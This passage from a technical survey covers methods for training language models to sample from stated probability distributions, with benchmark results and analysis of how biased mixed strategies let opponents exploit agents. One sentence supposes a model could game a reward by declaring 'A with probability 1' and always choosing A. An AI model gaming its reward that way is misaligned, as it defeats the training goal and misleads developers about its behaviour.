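Most names the tuned models produced were not among the 200 training names, so the models had learned more than the list itself. The untuned models would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropy.

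The effect also carried over to other requests. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 gave nearly uniform numbers for new ranges, such as 1 to 45, and for new wordings of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues then took six kinds of request (names, African countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations), trained on five and tested on the sixth. Entropy on the omitted kind rose for all three models, but for countries and fruits it stayed well below that of models also trained on those requests.

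Entropy and the number of different answers measure how varied a model's answers are, not how closely they match the target probabilities. An agent told to choose between two options with a 70/30 split should have an entropy of 0.611 nats. If it reaches the maximum of 0.693, it is choosing each option half the time. These results show that a small amount of training can undo a model's tendency to concentrate on a few answers, but they don't show that a model can follow unequal probabilities in its prompt.

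In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2024), Hu, Jain and colleagues used random integers to motivate another training method, based on generative flow networks. It trains a model to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If every valid integer earns the same reward, the model must learn to produce each one equally often, whereas ordinary reward training gives it no incentive to use more than one. The reward defines the target distribution, so the method does not teach a model to read a target from the prompt.

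### Soft and hard targets

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on prompts that name a mathematical distribution and its parameters and ask for one random number from it. They compared two ways of turning the distribution into training examples.

In soft-target training, software works out the correct probability of every possible next token. It lists the valid answers with their probabilities and splits each answer into tokens. After a partial answer *p*, the target probability of next token *v* is

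*q*(*v* | *p*) = (total probability of answers that begin with *p* and then *v*) / (total probability of answers that begin with *p*).

Suppose the model should choose uniformly among 1, 10 and 12, and each digit is one token.

| Answer so far | Target probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "1": 1 |
| 1 | end of answer: 1/3, "0": 1/3, "2": 1/3 |
| 10 | end of answer: 1 |
| 12 | end of answer: 1 |

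All three answers begin with "1", so that token has a probability of 1. The model then chooses among the answers at the next token, and multiplying the token probabilities in each row gives each answer a probability of 1/3.

The formula matters more when some first tokens begin more answers than others. If 2 is also a valid answer, each of the four answers should have a probability of 1/4. Three of them begin with "1", so the targets for the first token are 3/4 for "1" and 1/4 for "2". A model that gave the two first tokens equal probability would answer 2 half the time.

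At each training step, the software draws one answer, such as 10, and compares the model's next-token probabilities with the targets at every position in it. After the "1", the comparison covers all three possible continuations, so a single example trains the model on the whole distribution.

In hard-target training, each example is the prompt followed by the drawn answer. A training step on the answer 10 makes "0" more likely after "1" and makes the other two continuations less likely. Later steps on 1 and 12 shift the probabilities in other directions, and these shifts balance only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the draws. Hard-target training therefore needs many draws for each prompt. Baldelli and colleagues used 1,988 updates per model for hard targets and 189 for soft targets. The median training time on four A100 processors was about 18 minutes with hard targets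 and 2 minutes with soft ones.

The soft-target loss also depends on the decoding temperature, because it compares the targets with probabilities computed from logits divided by that temperature. Baldelli and colleagues set the temperature to 1 in both training and testing. A developer who runs an agent at 0.7 could train it at 0.7 instead.

Continuous distributions have infinitely many possible answers, so the software rounds values to five decimals. For soft targets, it keeps at most 1,001 of these values and assigns the probability of anything more extreme to the lowest and highest values kept. This is harmless for a uniform distribution but can distort one with heavy tails.

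### Results on 12 models

The 12 models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families and had between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. Their developers had already post-trained them, and Baldelli and colleagues turned off reasoning in the models that have it. Training covered 24 families of distributions. The tests used those 24 families with new parameter values, plus 12 families absent from training, including a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities and a mixture of bell curves with four separate peaks.

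The next table gives the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and the target distribution, divided by the width of the target's middle 90 per cent. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times in independent calls. A perfect sampler would score about 0.01 on a uniform target.

| Model | New families: before / soft / hard | New parameters: before / soft / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.356 / 0.177 / 0.166 | 0.362 / 0.287 / 0.086 |
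| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 / 0.097 / 0.116 | 0.227 / 0.074 / 0.053 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 / 0.104 / 0.120 | 0.265 / 0.083 / 0.057 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 / 0.149 / 0.112 | 0.773 / 0.064 / 0.048 |

Across all 12 models, training typically cut the distance by a factor of two to four. On new families, even the best distances were about ten times what a perfect sampler would get on a uniform target. Models trained on hard targets did better on new parameters, but they had received ten times as many updates. When Baldelli and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates, they found no statistically significant difference.

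A few of the scores from before training exaggerate the improvement. GPT-OSS 20B once answered a request for a small count with about 10³¹, and a single answer that large can dominate an average distance. Baldelli and colleagues report that such answers roughly doubled the model's overall score.

When Baldelli and colleagues reworded the training prompt in four ways, the worst score of either tuned version still beat the best score of the original model, so the models had not simply memorized the prompt's wording. Choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results did not close the gap, except for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B.

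Baldelli and colleagues also ran the method of Zhang and colleagues on their own test. It improved three of four models, but the KL divergence from the target distribution was still 2.7 to 5.7 times higher than after training on soft or hard targets. On Zhang and colleagues' test, each method did better on two models. What a model learns therefore seems to depend a good deal on the kind of target it trains on.

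### Open-ended requests and lost arithmetic

Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who can write down a distribution can sample from it with a random-number generator, which is exact and takes less compute. They think training is mainly useful for requests that only imply a distribution, such as "Name a random city". To test such requests, they wrote 102 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each.

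Before training, Qwen3 14B put 90 per cent of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens. After training, it spread that 90 per cent over 536 tokens with soft targets and 194 with hard targets. The share of different answers rose from 11 per cent to 49 per cent with soft targets and 36 per cent with hard targets. When asked for a random day of the week, the model answered "Wednesday" 80 per cent of the time before training. After training, its most common answer came up about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for each day in a uniform choice.

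Eight of the 12 models gave a greater variety of answers after training. Llama 3.2 3B's share of different answers fell from 36 per cent to 18 or 19 per cent, although this model also spread its probability over more first tokens. Different first tokens can still lead to the same few answers.

These requests have no agreed target distribution, so the test can measure only variety. A test with a definite target gave mixed results. Baldelli and colleagues used the task in which a model must write medical exam questions and spread the correct answers evenly over four positions. Qwen3 14B's TV distance fell from 0.28 to 0.18 with soft targets and 0.19 with hard ones, still far above the 0.02 that chance would produce in 1,000 questions. Llama 3.2 3B's distance rose from 0.07 to 0.19. Soft-target training also made seven of the models write fewer questions that the software could read.

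The clearest loss was in arithmetic. Scores fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, but rose slightly on average across three tests of knowledge and common sense. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on thousands of short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to work problems out. This would be a poor exchange for an agent that must calculate its own probabilities, because it would follow its chosen probabilities more accurately but choose them less well.

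The effect of training on overall scores across five general tests varied by model. Qwen3 14B's score rose from 0.68 to 0.72 with both methods, while GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and to 0.39 with hard ones. Most of the smaller models also scored lower after training. Nearly all the models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so training had not simply flattened their probabilities everywhere, which would have made those predictions worse.

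### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues trained on a much wider range of material, using a method they call Spectrum Tuning. Their collection has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, ratings by individual people, poems in a given form and draws from numerical distributions.

Most training examples contain a description of a task followed by many outputs from it in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the description allows, in the right proportions. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. One in five examples has no description, so the model has to infer the task from the outputs alone.

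This format should discourage the quota filling that models show when they write many draws in one response. If the description fully specifies a coin, earlier tosses do not help predict the next one. A model that favoured tails after a run of heads would therefore predict the training data worse than one that ignored the run.

Sorensen and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B for one pass over the data. They then tested the tuned models on tasks from sources absent from the training data. On multiple-choice tasks, the tuned model had a lower loss on the answers than its base model in 14 of 15 comparisons. On free text, it mostly matched the base model. It also had the best factual calibration of the three versions (base, ordinarily post-trained and Spectrum-tuned) in 9 of 15 comparisons.

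One of those tasks is to predict individual people's answers to a survey of values. The ordinary post-trained Gemma picked the right answer 40.4 per cent of the time and the Spectrum-tuned one 42.6 per cent. But the ordinary model's average loss was much higher (4.10 against 1.36), because it gave very little probability to the answers it did not pick.

Sorensen and colleagues report that the method also often improves the match to known target distributions, and they believe it is the first to beat base models at this. However, most of the gain is over ordinary post-training, and base models are unreliable samplers too.

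### Why one reward for a whole group teaches nothing

A reward for one answer at a time cannot reflect whether a model gives its answers at the right frequencies. This makes it difficult to train sampling with reinforcement learning, which otherwise seems well suited to the task because it works on the model's own answers.

Arabi and colleagues built on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that already samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each response *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

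A model trained with GRPO learns nothing if every response in a group gets the same reward, such as a score for how closely the group's frequencies match the target. Suppose the target is 30 per cent heads and a group of ten has eight heads and two tails. The group's TV distance from the target is 0.5, so every response gets a reward of −0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is also −0.5, so every advantage is 0. The same happens however far the group is from the target. Arabi and colleagues ran a short trial in which the update was zero at every step.

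They then tried splitting 256 responses into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. This gives a signal, but a poor one, because if one subgroup happens to be closer to the target, all its responses become more likely, including those that name the overproduced outcome.

The score is also biased, because even a perfect sampler's groups differ from the target by chance. Arabi and colleagues give an example in which one common outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 rare outcomes share the other 0.1. A model that always gives the common outcome has a TV distance of 0.1, while a perfect sampler's groups of 64 have an average distance of 0.106. The reward therefore favours the model that never gives a rare outcome. The typical error on most of the targets was about 0.55 at both the start and the end of training.

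### The witness advantage

A useful reward has to tell each response whether its own outcome is too common or too rare, and by how much. Arabi and colleagues derive one from a simple measure of error,

*D* = Σ (π(*x*) − *q*(*x*))²,

where π(*x*) is the model's probability of outcome *x* and *q*(*x*) is the target. *D* is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

To reduce *D*, training has to change the weights in the direction in which it falls fastest. Differentiating and reversing the sign gives that direction:

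Σ 2(*q*(*x*) − π(*x*)) ∇π(*x*),

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the weights. Because ∇π(*x*) equals π(*x*) ∇ln π(*x*), this is the same as

Σ π(*x*) × 2(*q*(*x*) − π(*x*)) × ∇ln π(*x*).

The factor π(*x*) turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples, so software can estimate the sum by sampling outcomes from the model and adjusting the log-probability of each by 2(*q*(*x*) − π(*x*)). GRPO makes updates of this form, with the advantage as the multiplier.

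The software does not know π(*x*), but it can estimate it from how often the other responses in the group gave the same outcome. This leave-one-out frequency is correct on average, because the other responses are independent draws from the model. The result is what Arabi and colleagues call the witness advantage:

*A*ᵢ = 2(*q*(*x*ᵢ) − leave-one-out frequency of *x*ᵢ).

The name comes from statistics, where a witness function shows where two distributions differ.

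For each heads response in the group with eight heads and two tails, seven of the other nine responses are heads, so its advantage is 2(0.3 − 7/9), or about −0.96. For each tails response, one of the other nine is tails, so its advantage is 2(0.7 − 1/9), or about +1.18. The average advantage over all ten responses is −0.53. After GRPO subtracts this average, each heads response has an advantage of −0.43 and each tails response has +1.71, so training moves the model toward tails.

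When the software scores a response, it leaves that response out of the frequency count because including it would discourage rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome has a target probability of 0.01 and the group has 64 responses. If the count included the response being scored, the frequency of the outcome it named would be at least 1/64, or about 0.016. Every response that named the outcome would then get a negative advantage before centering, even if the model produced the outcome far too rarely.

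Subtracting the group average brings back a little of this effect, because that average also depends on the response. Arabi and colleagues prove that for a group of *G* responses, the distribution that training optimizes for is within a TV distance of 1/(*G* − 2) of the target, which is at most 0.016 for the groups of 64 they used. For the coin, training would optimize for 29.7 per cent heads instead of 30.

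### Why the size of the error matters

A simpler reward keeps only the sign of the witness advantage, giving +1 to outcomes that are too rare in the group and −1 to those that are too common. It works well for common outcomes but fails for rare ones.

With 64 responses, an outcome's leave-one-out frequency is computed from the other 63, so it is either 0 or at least 0.016. Whether the target is 0.001 or 0.01, the sign is +1 when no other response has the outcome and −1 when any does, so it doesn't distinguish between the two targets. Before centering, an outcome with a target of 0.001 keeps a positive average reward until the model gives it a probability of about 0.011, which is 11 times its target.

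For a target of 0.001, the full witness advantage is +0.002 when no other response has the outcome and −0.030 when one does. For a target of 0.01, the figures are +0.020 and −0.012. For both targets, the gains and losses cancel on average when the model's probability equals the target.

Arabi and colleagues also found this difference in training. On Zipf distributions, which have a few common outcomes and many rare ones, the median TV distance ended at 0.60 with signs alone and 0.10 with the full advantage. On the other training targets, the two rewards did about equally well, at 0.15 and 0.13. A developer training an agent to audit one tax return in a thousand would need the full advantage or much larger groups.

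### Fit, transfer and remaining error

All the experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a main run took about an hour on one processor. The model trained on 80 targets from five families, including biased coins and counts of successes. The table shows the median excess TV (the distance beyond what chance would produce) and includes supervised training on the same targets for comparison. The first two rows leave out Zipf targets.

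| Targets | Before training | Witness advantage | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.101 | below 0.101 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.094 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The training removed 79 per cent of the error on targets the model had practised, 67 per cent on new parameters and 36 per cent on new families. Supervised training did better on familiar families and slightly worse on new ones. An excess of 0.376 is still very large, so a developer could not rely on such a model for families of distributions it was not trained on.

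Unlike the training prompts, the prompts for new families also listed the valid outcomes. When Arabi and colleagues removed these lists, three-quarters of the improvement remained, so most of it did not come from copying them. In a separate run where the training prompts also included lists, the method removed only 24 per cent of the error on new families.

Some error remained even on the training targets. For the coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target. Most of the remaining error was on binomial and Poisson targets, which are distributions over counts. The model's answers there were much too spread out, so training a model not to concentrate its answers can evidently leave them too random.

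Results were better on tasks with at most six options, which resemble an agent's choice among a few actions. Arabi and colleagues trained the same model on their urn and opinion tasks, with the probabilities in the prompt. Training cut the median excess TV on new prompts of both kinds by 80 to 92 per cent, to 0.04 or less. It also removed 61 to 72 per cent of the error on a task not used in training, about the book preferences of different groups of readers.

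### How much general ability does training cost?

Arabi and colleagues report that supervised training lowered accuracy on the exam questions of MMLU from 58.4 to 48.2 per cent, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 51.2 to 28.1. With the witness advantage, the scores were 58.3 and 52.8, about the same as before training. The urn and opinion training lowered MMLU accuracy a little more, by 2.1 points.

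Baldelli and colleagues also used supervised training, but their models' MMLU scores rose slightly on average. Zhang and colleagues state that their tuning did not make the models less useful. So supervised training does not always damage a model as much as it damaged the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

Model size may explain part of the difference. In the study with 12 models, Qwen3 1.7B is the closest match to that model. Its overall score fell from 0.451 to 0.394 with soft targets and was almost unchanged at 0.450 with hard ones. Qwen3 14B improved with both. But GPT-OSS 20B lost more than most of the small models, so size cannot be the only cause.

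The tests also differ. Baldelli and colleagues used short versions of each benchmark with 100 questions. At that size, a change of a few points in one model could be chance, although a ten-point drop would stand out in an average over 12 models. They did not use IFEval, where Arabi and colleagues found the largest loss. Their models may have suffered a similar loss, since more than half of them followed the required format less often on the exam-writing task after soft-target training.

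The comparison between reward and supervised training is not entirely fair, either. The reward training included a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original version, and the supervised training did not. A similar penalty might have protected the supervised model too. The experiment used only one model and one supervised recipe. It supports the witness advantage as a gentle method but does not show that supervised training has to be harsh.

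### Strategies a model works out for itself

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt named the distribution or gave its probabilities, but an agent in a game has to find the probabilities first. The closest evidence comes from the urn and opinion prompts in which Arabi and colleagues left the model to infer the probabilities. Training with stated probabilities still removed 56 to 69 per cent of the error on these prompts.

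In the sibling task, the model must work out the valid pairs before choosing one. Training directly on this task removed 35 to 39 per cent of the error when all pairs were equally likely.

Counting balls or matching siblings takes one short step, but finding the equilibrium of matching pennies takes a calculation, which models usually do in a reasoning trace. Neither Arabi and colleagues nor Baldelli and colleagues trained on such traces. Responses in the reward training had at most 24 tokens, and the supervised training ran with reasoning turned off.

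That gap matters because, in many of the traces Foster read, the model calculated the right mixture and then argued for a single action. If a trace ends with "so I will choose Right", the context no longer calls for a random choice, and even a model that samples stated distributions perfectly will answer Right. Training would have to change the conclusions the model reaches in its traces, or get it to stop reasoning once it has the mixture and sample from it.

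The witness advantage could in principle be used to train models that reason before they act, since it depends only on the action that the parser finds in a response. The proof covers responses of any bounded length. A developer could give a model games with known equilibria, let it reason, and reward each response according to how common its action was in the group. Soft targets are harder to apply to such models, because the probability of an action is then a sum over all possible reasoning traces.

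Such training requires the developer to know the right probability for each action. Rewarding a model for matching whatever probabilities it writes down would be risky, because the model could earn a perfect score by always writing "A with probability 1" and choosing A.

### Whether the skill survives later training

None of the four studies trained a model to sample and then put it through another round of ordinary reward training. In theory, a KL penalty would preserve a 70/30 split only if the later rewards were equal for both actions. Even a slightly higher reward for the more likely action could shift the split further toward it.

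The experiments on OLMo-2 support the same conclusion, since its samples moved further from their targets at every stage of post-training. Spectrum Tuning may be especially vulnerable to this drift, because it starts from a base model and does not teach it to chat, so a developer who wanted an assistant would have to add that training afterwards.

Training the model to sample in the last stage would avoid the problem, but the model might lose some of what earlier stages taught, as happened with arithmetic. A developer could also mix the two kinds of training. Because the witness advantage only replaces the reward in GRPO, a single run could include maths problems scored for correct answers and sampling prompts scored for frequencies. The maths problems would protect the model's reasoning, while the sampling prompts would keep penalizing the model whenever its choices became too concentrated.

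## What an unfaithful mixture costs

Even after training, a model's action frequencies differ from their targets. An error of ten percentage points can reduce one agent's payoff by almost nothing and another's by a large fraction.

### The driver and the matching pennies player

If the absent-minded driver goes on with probability *p*, his expected payoff is 4/3 − 3(*p* − 2/3)², so small deviations from the optimal 2/3 lower it only slightly. It is 1.32 at *p* = 0.6, 1.28 at 0.8, 1.17 at 0.9, and 1 if he always goes on.

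A matching pennies player has no such margin. If she shows heads with probability *t* and her opponent knows *t*, she gets 1.5 − |*t* − 1/2| on average and he gets 1.5 + |*t* − 1/2|. Each percentage point of bias moves 0.01 from her to him because he changes his reply to exploit it. Once *t* exceeds one half, he shows tails every time.

The two games have different payoffs, so the next table also gives each loss as a share of the gain from randomizing. The driver earns 1/3 more with the best mixture than with the best deterministic rule, and the pennies player earns 1/2 more.

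| Error in the probability | Driver's loss | Pennies player's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.0003 (0.1%) | 0.01 (2%) |
| 5 points | 0.0075 (2%) | 0.05 (10%) |
| 10 points | 0.03 (9%) | 0.10 (20%) |
| 20 points | 0.12 (36%) | 0.20 (40%) |
| 33 points | 0.33 (100%) | 0.33 (67%) |

The same error loses the pennies player more money when the stakes are larger. Yang and Zhang gave models a version in which the player wins or loses $1.50 when it picks heads and $1.00 when it picks tails. The equilibrium is to pick heads with probability 0.4, which breaks even on average. Against an opponent who knows the model's actual probabilities, every ten percentage points of deviation from 0.4 cost the model an average of 25 cents a game. The models worked out the right probabilities in their reasoning but did not follow them when they played. A model that always picked tails, the more likely action at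 equilibrium, would lose $1.00 in every game once its opponent noticed.

Post-trained models most often fail by always taking the likelier action, and the resulting loss varies widely between versions of the driver's problem. In the original, the driver would always go on and lose a quarter of the best payoff. In the three-junction example from Tewolde and colleagues, the payoff falls from 1.83 to 1, a loss of 45 per cent. If the motel in the original were worth −1 instead of 1, the driver should go on with probability 0.4 and would earn 0.8. Exiting would then be the likelier action, and always exiting earns 0, so he would lose the entire payoff.

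### The server patrol

Gu and colleagues measured the harm in their server-inspection test. They instructed the model to select each of the four servers with equal probability, so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit its choices. Since the prompt included both the probabilities and the reason for them, any bias in the model's choices is a failure to carry out the strategy.

They sent this prompt 1,024 times to each of three Gemini models. The table gives the success rate of an attacker who always picks the least inspected server. This rate is 1 minus that server's share of inspections.

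| Model | Attacker's success | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform inspection | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | about 1 in 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |

Gu and colleagues calculated the success rates from the observed frequencies rather than staging an attack. Their calculation assumes that the attacker knows those frequencies and that they stay the same. Picking the least inspected server after the fact also exaggerates the attacker's success a little. Even against a perfect sampler, the calculated success rate over 1,024 calls would be about 76.6 per cent rather than 75, because chance alone would make one server's frequency fall below a quarter. This effect is far too small to explain the results.

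The attacker would need far fewer than 1,024 observations. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70 per cent of calls and server B in almost 30 per cent. After watching ten inspections, an attacker would have a 94 per cent chance of having seen both B and C inspected, and neither A nor D. He could then attack A or D and almost certainly succeed.

TV distance is a poor guide to how much an agent loses by playing an unfaithful mixture. An agent that divides its inspections equally among three servers and never inspects the fourth has a TV distance of only 0.25 from the target, but the attacker always succeeds by attacking the fourth. An agent that inspects one server 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent has a larger distance, 0.45, but still blocks one attack in ten.

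### How much an opponent could gain

Foster estimated an opponent's gains in his matching pennies game. For each prompt version, he randomly split the model's replies in half. He used one half to find the single action that would have earned the opponent the most, then calculated what that action earned against the other half.

The split prevents chance from looking like a weakness. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side comes up 62 per cent of the time on average. An opponent who based his action on those tosses and was scored on the same ones would seem to gain about 8 per cent over his equilibrium payoff, but he would gain nothing on average against new tosses.

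The next table gives the estimated gains as percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes and prompt versions. All the models reasoned before they answered. Brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Without a random-number tool | With the tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 [10.1, 17.3] |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 [8.9, 13.3] |
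| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 [4.0, 9.2] |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 [2.1, 5.8] |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 [−1.9, 9.3] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 [−7.3, 4.3] |

With the tool, the gains against Luna and Haiku are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this does not prove that those models are safe. Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, and its interval is wider because Foster collected a quarter as many replies from it. He also calculated that an opponent who knows a model's exact probabilities could gain at most 14.3 per cent against Haiku and 18.5 per cent against Luna. Foster defined these measures after reading the replies, so they are exploratory.

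Gemma's results show why frequency errors can mislead. Its average distance from the equilibrium frequencies was slightly larger with the tool (19.1 points) than without it (18.5), yet the opponent's gain fell by more than half. The gain fell because of Gemma's play at *k* = 2. Its pooled share of Top there was about 50 per cent in both conditions, but it randomized its choices only with the tool, whereas without it they followed the order of the list.

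### The opponent's gain and the model's loss

In symmetric matching pennies, the model loses whatever the opponent gains, but in Foster's asymmetric game the two players' combined earnings vary. The following table shows what happens at *k* = 8 with a base prize of $100 if the opponent makes the best reply to each of three kinds of play. The payoffs follow from the rules of the game.

| Model's play | Opponent's best reply | Opponent's payoff, equilibrium / exploiting | Model's payoff, equilibrium / exploited |
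|---|---|---|---|
| Row, always Top | Right | $150 / $200 | $187.50 / $100 |
| Column, always Right | Bottom | $187.50 / $200 | $150 / $100 |
| Column, Left 31% of the time | Top | $187.50 / about $314 | $150 / about $169 |

Column should choose Left 12.5 per cent of the time. A model that never chooses Left raises its opponent's payoff only 7 per cent above equilibrium, but loses a third of its own equilibrium payoff. Gemini almost never chose Left, even with the tool. Its average exploitability of 6.6 per cent therefore understates how much it could lose as Column.

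Nemotron made the opposite error, choosing Left in 31 per cent of replies with the tool. Each extra percentage point of Left earns a Row player who chooses Top another $7, because Top then wins the $800 prize more often. Judging by the pooled frequencies, this one case accounts for about four-fifths of the average gain against Nemotron. But Nemotron would also earn more than in equilibrium, because an opponent who always chooses Top usually loses to Right, so a developer who cares only about the agent's own earnings has no reason to count the error as a cost.

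How much Row gains from an error depends on its direction as well as its size. Row gains $1 if Left is played one point too rarely, and $7 if it is played one point too often. Without the tool, Nemotron tended to choose the first-listed action, so in some prompts it played Left far too often. At the $100 base prize, it chose Left in about 91 per cent of replies when the prompt listed Left first. A Row player who knew the order could have earned about $736 a game by choosing Top.

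### Many copies of one player

An opponent who has studied one human player learns little about the next, but a language model's separate calls all use the same weights, and in Foster's game they usually produced the same choice. Without the tool, two replies to the same Row prompt agreed at least 90 per cent of the time, except Gemini's at *k* = 4.

Foster therefore warns that an opponent could learn from one agent and use what it learned against others that run the same model with similar prompts. His split-sample test does this by choosing the opponent's action from one set of replies and measuring its payoff against another, with every reply taken from a separate conversation. For the commercial models, each set contained only five replies per prompt version.

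The risk grows as more people use the same model. If 100 shops use the same model and prompt to make a daily decision, a competitor who watches them all sees 100 choices on the first day, compared with 25 choices in 25 days if he watches only one. Foster compares this to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. A competitor who has access to the model and can guess the prompt may not need to watch any shops, because he can send the prompt to the model himself as often as he likes.

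### When the cost is small or zero

An opponent who never learns of the bias cannot exploit it. If he keeps showing heads and tails equally often, the matching pennies player gets 1.5 on average, however often she shows heads.

A small bias is also hard to exploit. Suppose a model shows heads 55 per cent of the time, and its opponent plays to beat whichever side he has seen more often. After 25 observations, he has only a 69 per cent chance of having identified the favoured side. His expected gain is 0.019 per round, compared with 0.05 if he knew the bias. After 400 observations, it is about 0.048. If the model shows heads 98 per cent of the time, a single observation is nearly always enough to identify the favoured side.

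These calculations assume that the opponent's observations come from the same prompt, or from prompts that produce the same bias. How far a bias carries over to other prompts depends on its cause. With reasoning but no tool, Gemma as Row chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompt versions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, so an opponent who had seen one version could predict Gemma's choice on nearly all the others. At *k* = 2, Gemma's choice followed the order of the list, so a prediction based on one order would fail when the order changed. Foster did not test opponents who learn as they play, and he leaves open whether the biases persist in other settings.

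The rock-paper-scissors programs in Misaki and Akiba's experiment learned as they played, and 100 games were enough for them to beat a model that chose freely.

Many tasks have no opponent and a best deterministic action. In these tasks, a model's tendency to give the likelier answer can work better than a faithful mixture. Suppose a coding agent believes that a bug is in file A with probability 0.7 and in file B with probability 0.3, and has time to open only one. If it always opens A, it finds the bug 70 per cent of the time. If it opens each file with the probability that the bug is there, it finds the bug 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, of the time.

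Variation between prompts can also hide a bias. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 50 paraphrases of a request, with the actions in random order. They compared their string prompt with this and other methods, such as raising the temperature or giving examples. Of those alternatives, paraphrasing and shuffling came closest to the target when the actions were meant to be equally likely. It worked less well with unequal targets, since shuffling can cancel a preference for a position but cannot make a model choose one action three times as often as another.

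If the software secretly shuffles the options before each decision, an opponent who can't see the prompts can't predict the choices. But the randomness then comes from the software, and the model's choice for any given prompt may be as predictable as before.

The driver's average payoff depends on when the prompt changes. Suppose a model always chooses the first option on the list. If the software shuffles the list before each junction, the model continues with independent probability 1/2 at each one and earns 1.25 on average. If the software shuffles the list only once per journey, the model either exits at the first junction or drives past both, and earns 0.5 on average. An observer who counted only the choices at the first junction would see the same fifty-fifty split in both cases.
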